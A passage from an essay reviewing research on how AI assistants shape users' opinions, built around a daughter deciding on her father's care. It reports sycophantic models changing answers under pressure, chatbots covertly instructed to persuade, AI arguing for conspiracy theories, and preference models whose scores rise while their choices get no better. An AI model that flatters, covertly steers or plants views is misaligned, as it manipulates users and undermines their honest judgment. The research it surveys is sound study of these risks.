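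The likely explanation is that the chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered. Their answers became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Sycophancy had some effect, because the more sycophantic version didn't bring people together, though it didn't drive them further apart than deciding alone did. Participants also found that version less useful and enjoyable. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, although Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with milder flattery.

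This is the best evidence that ordinary assistants don't simply harden people's opinions. It may not apply well to the daughter, who has more invested in her view of herself than someone forecasting a share price has in the forecast, and who talks to her assistant for weeks. A different concern is that if people who start far apart end up closer together after talking to the same model, the model is shifting their opinions. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI steers people towards mainstream consensus and expert opinion. That is often an improvement on questions of fact. On subjective tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't measure whether decisions got better, but participants became more confident in them.

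### Pushing back is also steering

If an assistant never pushes back, the daughter's endorsement is empty because she only holds her earlier opinion more firmly. Pushing back requires somebody to decide when, about what and how hard to do it, and those decisions influence what she concludes. A neutral reply doesn't avoid the problem if she takes it as approval.

To remedy this in Opus 4.7, Anthropic built artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways real users push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. This trains Claude towards Anthropic's view of good advice, as its own model interprets it, rather than towards the user's momentary approval. Sharma and colleagues' findings support that change, but it means a user's endorsement will partly depend on when Anthropic thinks people need contradicting. Rewarding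 the assistant for the user's later approval wouldn't avoid this problem, because the assistant can influence that approval too.

It is also hard to tell when agreement is a fault. If the assistant gives the correct price of a room and takes it back when the daughter objects, it has failed her. If it suggests that her marriage should come first and she answers that her father matters more, it probably should give way, because the standard is supposed to be her values. The two cases would look much the same to a grader checking whether the assistant holds its position. Some of the 38% in conversations about spirituality may be legitimate deference of the second kind.

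The dilemma is less severe than it first appears, because steering comes in degrees. An assistant that would challenge her about equally whichever way she leaned is not pushing her towards its own conclusion. But equal challenge can't be a general rule, because an assistant that objects to everybody is as uninformative as one that always agrees, and people with good reasons for their view need less resistance than people with bad ones.

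### Some middle courses

A modest rule is that the assistant should change its answer only when the user supplies a new fact or argument, not merely because she objects. This suits factual questions if the assistant checks what she supplies. Iyer notes that in *SycEval*, rebuttals with citations were the most likely to lead models to a wrong answer. But on questions of value, her objection may itself be new information.

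The Penn State researchers suggest letting users control how models use personal context. An assistant that didn't know which way a user leaned couldn't echo that view, but it would be less useful, as it would be if it gave a fixed list of considerations. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but noted that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. An assistant that knew nothing about the user could not have given that answer.

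An assistant that asks for a user's reasons introduces fewer of its own ideas than one that argues. If the daughter answers that the home is best because her father needs company, she may notice that she has never asked him whether he is lonely. Or she may rehearse the case she already had and feel better about it, particularly if the assistant compliments her on it. The choice of questions also influences her, because "What would he say?" and "What would this do to your marriage?" are both fair but direct her attention to different considerations.

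The most demanding option is for the assistant to give the strongest case against her view. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that this would make her somewhat less certain, but that she would also think the assistant biased and prefer one that agreed with her. Presenting the opposing case as an exercise she can ask for might help, so that she doesn't mistake it for the assistant's verdict. The assistant would still have to choose what to argue for. If she leans towards the care home, the opposing case could be for her spare room or for carers at her father's flat, and she may think seriously only about the one the assistant picks.

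## Experiments in which people come to endorse views that were planted

Flattery makes people surer of what they already think. The daughter's endorsement would be worth even less if an assistant could give her a new view that she then stood by and found reasons for. Researchers can test whether this happens by planting a view themselves, so they know where it came from whatever the person says about it.

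### Swapped photographs

The best-known method started as a card trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes what happened on the trials with a swap:

1. The experimenter held up the two photographs, with a card showing the other face hidden behind the visible one.
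2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using a sleeve to cover the photograph the participant had chosen.
4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had turned down, and explained why they had chosen it.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's recorded choice or answer, and people often defend the swapped one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which later applied the method to AI training, reports that participants in the experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who named the effect, noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they generally explained a choice they hadn't made. At the end, before learning about the trick, almost all the participants said they would notice such a swap. Researchers have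 since found the same effect with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and financial decisions.

It may not be surprising that people lose track of which of two strangers they found prettier, since little depends on it. They ought to be better at keeping track of their moral views.

### Moral views and votes

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard survey with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to harm the innocent. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

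Some of the survey's statements were on a slip of paper lightly stuck over a second set with the opposite meaning. When the participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a stronger patch of glue there pulled the slip off. When the participant turned back to the first page, the same marks were beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that mass email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

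The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and about half of the reversed controversies, and usually supposed that they had misread the question. Including people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong brings these figures to 44% and 50%. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. The missed reversals had moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so many of these participants had expressed a fairly definite view.

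Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the trick had reversed. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own original view at least once. The raters also estimated how strongly each participant agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated with the rating on the page at least as well for accepted reversals (r = 0.71) as for untouched answers (r = 0.59). The fact that someone can give coherent reasons for a view is therefore poor evidence that they held it before.

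In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the method on voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how they meant to vote, then rated 12 issues on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed, such as petrol tax. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in an identical sheet with answers that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the real answers.

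The experimenter changed about seven answers for each of 113 people in this way. When participants had to explain the altered answers, they corrected no more than 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant to show which coalition they favoured, and 92% of participants accepted a score that favoured the opposing coalition. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score, while those of 47 people with unaltered answers moved 1.7 millimetres. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

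Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of these voters were willing to consider changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so the share whom the trick made willing to consider it is closer to a third. The researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session, so the study can't show whether anyone would have voted differently.

### Arguing for the planted answer

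*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, that tested whether planted views last. Participants used a tablet app to rate 12 political proposals, such as moving control of schools from local to national government. The app then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. All participants read these answers aloud and said whether they agreed with them, and half also had to explain their reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers waited until the end of that week to tell participants that the app had changed their answers.

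Participants accepted about half the altered answers. Across both experiments, those who had only read out a planted answer moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale within minutes, and were still about 10 points closer a week later. Those who had argued for it moved about 30 points, and were still about 20 points closer a week later. By then, participants' views were on the opposite side of the scale from their original views for 41% of the accepted alterations in one experiment and 47% in the other, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the app had not altered.

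The researchers suggest that people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have said. Someone who believes she gave an answer last week, and remembers defending it, has some evidence that it is her view. It is reasonable for her to rely on that evidence, but she reaches the wrong conclusion because the record of her answer is false.

Asking for reasons may help some people catch a planted view and make others more attached to it. Participants who had to explain themselves corrected somewhat more of the altered answers (53% and 56%, compared with 44% and 46%), although that difference could be due to chance. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

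An AI assistant could give someone a false record without any sleight of hand. After two weeks, the daughter's assistant might begin a reply with "Since your main worry is his loneliness", when her main worry had been his falls. The error could be an ordinary mistake in its notes or a planted one, like the false preferences in Cahyono's tests. If the assistant then asked her why loneliness mattered so much, she might object that she had never said so, or she might readily give reasons. None of the choice-blindness experiments tested an assistant's summaries, so it is unclear how often people would object.

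### Swapped choices in AI training

Wu tested whether people whose choices between replies help train AI assistants would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of these comparisons, they saw the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. They failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). One worker had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The worker then saw the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

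The 91% overstates how often people adopted the planted choice. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the reply that had been swapped in. Another 34.5% fitted the reply the worker had originally chosen, as if some memory of it remained, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. AI raters did most of this classification, which Wu acknowledges as a limitation.

Wu then examined how much wrong labels would affect a preference model trained on such choices. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, reversed some of the labels at random and trained preference models of two sizes. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for better and worse replies. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check, barely changed when 10% of labels were reversed, with the smaller model picking the better reply only 0.9 percentage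 points less often.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% that were clearest left most of it intact. If people are also most likely to miss a swap when the choice was close, the swaps they miss would tend to be the more damaging ones.

Finally, Wu had the preference models choose the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. A model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, as expected, because reversing half the labels on two-way choices leaves only noise. More worryingly, the model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought its choices were improving.

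These results suggest that a company couldn't reliably find wrong labels by showing workers their supposed choices and asking for reasons. They don't show that anything like 91% of training labels are wrong, because nobody normally swaps a worker's choice, and the company would record the original one. AI judges aren't an easy replacement for the workers. Nine of the 15 models Wu tested almost always objected when told they had made the opposite choice, but the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time when a user recommended the other reply and asked for a second look.

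### Suggestions that appear as people write

AI writing tools can plant a view by suggesting how a sentence might continue, without falsifying anything. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for the way biased suggestions can shift a writer's opinion.

Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant displayed a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

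People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the side it favoured. They still wrote most of the text themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion in the other direction by a similar amount. Both effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but they show that people moved towards whichever side the researchers had picked.

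Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Of those whose view it supported, 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. Only a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

The people who wrote alone saw no suggestions, so the others may just have come across arguments they hadn't thought of, which would be a fairly innocent kind of influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people that tested this explanation.

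*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests, and some without an assistant after reading the AI's arguments as a list. The assistant moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing alone. The list moved them less, so new information can't be the whole explanation, although people may have paid less attention to a list than to text appearing in their own essay.

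The roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted their views. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't choose at random who would ignore the suggestions. Still, their shift would be hard to explain if people were persuaded only by words they had put into their own essays.

The other experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with an assistant moved from their earlier views towards the side it favoured, while people without one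 did not.

About three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", though none of them received fair suggestions. Such approval is therefore almost useless as evidence of fair treatment. Even if everyone would call fair suggestions balanced, by Bayes' rule a user's approval would multiply the odds that the suggestions were fair by only 1/0.75, or about 1.3.

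Telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not significantly reduce the shift in their views. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* (2026). This is surprising because Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of an AI arguing about politics. People may find it easier to discount somebody else's argument than a suggestion that becomes part of what they are already trying to write. This is only a guess, because the topics and the wording of the warnings also differed between the studies.

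The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they wrote, or adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting it, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

### Were people playing along?

Some participants in the swapping experiments may have noticed the trick and been too polite to mention it. In the park, Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They told people that they had no agenda, that they wouldn't judge anyone's opinions, and that it is normal to tick the wrong box on a form. Afterwards, they asked increasingly pointed questions, then showed people the trick and asked if they had suspected it. That last question would, if anything, encourage people to claim that they had. The British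 Psychological Society reports Johansson's view that interviews after the photograph experiment also ruled out politeness as an explanation.

Wu's workers did the task online, so they had no experimenter to embarrass, though people doing a paid task may not want to delay it by complaining. Politeness also doesn't readily explain why answers were still different after a week. Some of Strandberg and colleagues' participants may have wanted to look consistent, but they would have had to remember the planted answers to do so.

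Partial awareness is harder to rule out. About 40% of Wu's workers showed some sign of it, and nine who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire. Wu also cites research on pupil size which suggests that some people register a swap without reporting it. Some of the apparent endorsement may therefore have been half-hearted, which is another reason not to treat the rate of undetected swaps as the rate of sincere endorsement.

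The feeling that something is wrong isn't reliable either. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them. Rejecting them also changed people's later preferences. The daughter might similarly disown a view that was hers because it appeared in an unfamiliar form.

The samples limit how much to trust the exact rates. Wu's study had only 50 participants, and Strandberg and colleagues recruited theirs on a university campus in Sweden. People caught between 9% and about half of the swaps, depending on the material and the method, so no general rate applies to conversations with AI. But the effect has appeared in many settings. The writing experiments were also much larger and didn't rely on a false record, so participants could not have noticed a swap and kept quiet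 out of politeness.

### Weak opinions and settled values

People are more likely to notice changes to opinions they hold firmly. In Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments, participants' average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. In the park experiment, people also noticed more reversals of strong opinions, but they missed 31% of those where they had chosen the end of the scale. People who considered themselves politically engaged were no better at noticing changes in the Swedish election study or in Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment. In the latter, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning noticed more of the changes.

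The others did have some opinions to change, because the answers that the app left alone stayed fairly stable for a week. But the experiments probably overstate how easily someone could plant a view on a question that a person has already settled. This is limited comfort for the daughter, who asked the assistant because she wasn't sure. People tend to seek help with questions they are undecided about, and planting a view is easiest on those questions.

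The bigger difference is between a survey answer and a settled value. Ticking a box about school administration has no consequences for the person, who may never think about it again. In the election study, the trick didn't influence some people's voting intention, and about half of them explained this by their ideological identity or how they had voted before. One participant said after learning about the trick, "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!" The person had accepted the score but still felt that it didn't fit. Strandberg and colleagues say that little is known about how false feedback affects deeper values, some of which may change only around major life events, or not at all.

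So there is no evidence here that an assistant could easily stop the daughter loving her father or caring about her marriage. But the decision about the care home depends on how much each should count this winter, which is less settled. She could accept a planted answer to that question and still keep all her values. In the park experiment, people who rated general principles accepted reversals about as often as those who rated current controversies, so appealing to her principles might not protect her either.

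A planted view may be as good as the one it replaces, or better. Hall and colleagues interpret the election result partly as open-mindedness, since voters who believed that an opposing view was their own often gave knowledgeable arguments for it. Some of them may have ended up with a fairer picture of the other side. But the experimenters falsified each voter's score to favour the coalition that the voter didn't support, without considering which had the better policies. The voters' acceptance of the false scores is therefore no evidence of which coalition they had better reason to support.

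## Whether changes of mind made by AI last, and whether people stand by them later

In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, planted answers still affected people's opinions after a week, but nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a year, or whether people would have stood by their new opinions. If views planted by an assistant usually faded, or if people usually came to resent them, waiting before asking for someone's endorsement would be an easy safeguard.

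Suppose the friend asks the daughter about the care home again, a year after the move. The friend might want to know three things:

1. Persistence: does she still think the care home was right?
2. Later approval: is she glad that she came to think so, and content with how it happened?
3. Independence: would she be any less glad if the assistant had led her to the opposite view?

Whether a change of mind lasts and whether the person later approves of it can easily have different answers. A film can leave a man with a lasting fear of flying and make him wish he had never seen it. A woman can be glad that a friend once argued her into giving up meat, although she was eating it again by the summer. Carlsmith's brainwashed man still loves paperclips and approves of loving them, but his approval isn't independent of the brainwashing. Persistence is easier to measure than approval or its independence,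 since researchers only have to ask the same question twice.

### How long the changes last

Some of the most durable changes concern conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and an AI model then responded to those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, an unusually large drop for one conversation. According to *Just the Facts*, a later paper by the same researchers, the effect had not substantively changed after two months.

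*Just the Facts* reports new experiments with 2,193 Americans, in which researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what caused the drop in belief. In the first experiment, the original set-up reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers told another 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in this group fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different. This is encouraging, because a change that still happens when people know the AI's aim looks more like one they could endorse.

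But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more. If the warning had halved the effect, as Orchinik and Rand's warning did for political views, the researchers could easily have missed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* estimated that disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion on all 60 of the UK policy issues it covered. Knowing a chatbot's aim before a conversation is also different from approving of the outcome afterwards.

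Most of the believers became less sure without changing sides. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted about an unrelated topic. For most people, the change that lasted two months in the 2024 experiments was probably a loss of confidence.

Changes in opinion about policy fade much more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated a policy position, talked for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers invited everyone back in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the same positions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was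 no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

In an experiment in the same paper, people who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect.

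Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effects on people's moral ratings grew over time. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

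When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and was 6.81 when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 at the follow-up. The claim that the effects grew rests on standardized effect sizes. Neither average changed significantly between the conversation and the follow-up, so it is safer to conclude that the effects hadn't visibly faded.

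The design also makes the size of the effect hard to judge, because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, whatever happens in between. The control ratings started at about 5.5 on average, so they would be expected to move little. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation, but an experiment that pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

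They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed only slightly and inconsistently, so the chatbot may have affected one rating more than participants' overall moral outlook.

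*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to either weaken or strengthen people's political views. The AI only made people less confident, and the drop in confidence lasted up to 21 days. This fits the conspiracy results, but not Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation made people more certain.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose when people would discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, either alone or followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034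 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. On this topic, small influences hardly accumulated.

### Why some changes last longer than others

How long a change of mind lasts probably depends a good deal on the topic. In *Just the Facts*, the AI claimed that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Someone who learns this loses one reason to think the moon landing was faked, and is unlikely to regain it over the next few months. By contrast, the AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. People will forget most of those, while newspapers and friends keep giving them arguments for the other side. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the finding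 that the AI in *Just the Facts* reduced conspiracy beliefs by only 3.8 points when instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning.

The daughter's decision involves both kinds of change. If she learns that most of her father's falls happen at night, she will probably remember it. Her view of how much she owes him is more open to later influence, because she sees him every week and hears her brother's opinions about it.

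The amount of exposure also differs between the studies. The covert chatbot could argue only when someone brought up the policy, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. This is a good argument about politics, but it is less reassuring about personal decisions, since the daughter opened the app and raised the subject herself, evening after evening.

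Another reason is the timing of the follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier political experiments found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and the later follow-up found about 14% after 5 to 10 months. If the effect faded at a constant rate and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would have remained after one. So most of the loss seems to happen early, while a small part of the change fades slowly or not at all. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Still, a follow-up after two weeks, like that of Teng and colleagues, can't show much about what people will think after a year.

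People may act on a change of mind before it fades, so fading offers only limited protection. The donors' later choices showed no trace of the AI's influence, but the charity had already received their money. If the daughter signs the contract and sells her father's flat in the week after the conversations, it will make little difference whether the arguments would have stopped convincing her by spring. She will have to live with the decision, and may find new reasons for it that have nothing to do with the assistant.

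Waiting a month before deciding would help if a user stopped discussing the question with the assistant, but the user probably wouldn't. Suppose one conversation a month moves the user by 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives each month. The total would level off at about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. This assumes that repeated effects add up, a question that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves for future research.

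### Approval in the moment and after acting

The largest body of evidence on whether people approve comes from ratings of ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports in full Anthropic's study of how AI use can undermine people's judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values.

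Anthropic reports severe potential for false beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for handing over value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for handing over actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found at least moderate potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These rates are approximate. An AI graded the conversations, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The daughter's conversations might well count as mild under the study's definitions, since the assistant may have subtly influenced her values while she kept the final say.

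The researchers also studied a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or made a value judgment that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back with complaints such as "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations more favourably than average.

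The grader often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were partly built into the category, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings therefore don't establish that people enjoy being steered until they see the results. The study also compares different conversations rather than following anyone from early approval to later regret. A user who felt regret a month later would count only if they went back to the same conversation and said so.

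Users who adopted false beliefs are the more informative exception. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they now believed, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Someone who sends a scripted message and loses a partner can see from the partner's reaction that something went wrong. But a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy interprets other people's reactions through that belief, and may take a friend's alarm as further proof, so their continued approval isn't independent of the change.

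Regret can mislead too. A person may regret a message because it was badly received, even if it expressed exactly what they felt. The daughter may regret a decision she made carefully after fair advice if her father breaks a hip in his first week at the home, or be grateful for conversations that were slanted throughout if he makes friends there. Because her later approval will depend partly on how things turn out, it is a poor measure of how the assistant behaved.

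Training on thumbs-up ratings alone would risk rewarding these conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of dependence. Its choices did not substantially change the share of replies that encouraged such dependence.

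### What happens when people learn about the influence

Approval would be better evidence if it came from people who knew how the AI had influenced them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points from a starting average of about 55.

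At that point, participants rated the arguments of the AI that had misled them as stronger than those of the AI that argued against conspiracy theories (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after conversations with the misleading AI.

The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and in a second conversation, the AI rebutted the specific false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, reached 99% after the first conversation and ended at 10%. A second experiment, using a version of GPT-4o with its normal safeguards, had similar results.

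So people readily gave up these beliefs, although probably not just because they learned of the deception. In the writing experiments, learning afterwards of the assistant's bias made no significant difference. The debrief about conspiracy theories also gave people reasons to change their minds back, and those reasons may be why they did. If so, a change in values will be harder to undo, because an assistant that persuaded the daughter to put her marriage first may have made no false claims for a second conversation to rebut.

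The debrief was another conversation with a persuasive AI, and it left people less inclined to believe the theory than they had been at the start. That was an improvement here, because about nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. But on a question without a right answer, researchers who asked for people's considered view after such a debrief would partly be measuring the debrief's effect. Costello and colleagues also measured what people believed, which doesn't show whether they were glad to have had the conversation or resented how they acquired their belief.

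### A trial that would ask people directly

Teng and colleagues and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* both followed up by asking people to rate the same things again. A trial of reflective endorsement would also have to ask whether people approved of having changed their minds. Anthropic suggests user interviews, studies over several sessions and randomized trials as future work, and one trial could combine all three.

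It would need a question of value on which people can safely be influenced, so a father's care is out. Whether to support a local charity or one abroad might do. The trial could run like this:

1. Participants record their view. They also read short descriptions of ways an AI might influence them, such as mentioning only the points for one side, and say which they would accept.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of four conversations. In one, the AI selects true points that favour the local charity, and in another it selects true points that favour the one abroad. In the others, it either works through a balanced list or discusses something unrelated.
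3. Everyone gives their view again immediately, after a month and after six months.
4. At six months, the researchers show people their original answers and ask whether they are glad of where the conversation left them, whether they accept how it influenced them, and whether they would undo any change if they could. Half of each group learns how the AI chose its points before answering, and the other half learns afterwards.

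Showing people their real original answers matters because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many would misremember them. The explanation in step 4 should describe only how the AI chose its points, because arguing against anyone's current view would repeat the problem with the conspiracy debrief.

If the AI steers two groups in opposite directions, researchers can test whether approval depends on the direction without putting anybody through both conversations. Suppose that 80% of the people steered towards the local charity are glad of the outcome, and so are 80% of those steered towards the one abroad. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, so at most 20% of people would disapprove of each outcome. Even if no one would disapprove of both, at least 60% would approve whichever way they were steered, and their approval doesn't show which direction was better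 for them. If the figures were 80% and 30%, that minimum would be only 10%, so approval could depend much more on where the AI led people.

The trial would have to recruit about 3,400 people, which is close to the number that Velez and colleagues recruited. Four conversations and two disclosure times make eight groups, and each group would need about 290 people at the end to distinguish 80% approval from 70% reliably. If 69% of participants returned, as in the follow-up to the political conversations, the researchers would have to recruit about 420 for each group.

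High approval among people steered toward either charity wouldn't prove that the AI had done anything wrong, since both charities may be worth supporting. Comparing approval of the slanted conversations with approval of the balanced one is more useful for judging the AI's conduct. If 80% of people approved of the balanced conversation after learning how the AI chose its points, and 40% approved of the slanted ones, then an informed person's approval would double the odds that their conversation had been balanced.

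Some people would probably say at the start that they would never accept one-sided selection, then accept it six months later, knowing fully what the AI had done. The trial could count these people and compare the result with the same count in the group that discussed something unrelated, to see how many would have changed their minds anyway.

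## Whether a well-meaning AI can still lead moral reflection astray

In such a trial, the AI slants some conversations because researchers tell it to. An assistant that had no favourite charity and only tried to help people think may still need checking. It would rely on people's reactions to learn what is good for them, and those reactions may be least reliable where its help is most unusual.

### Human values on unfamiliar inputs

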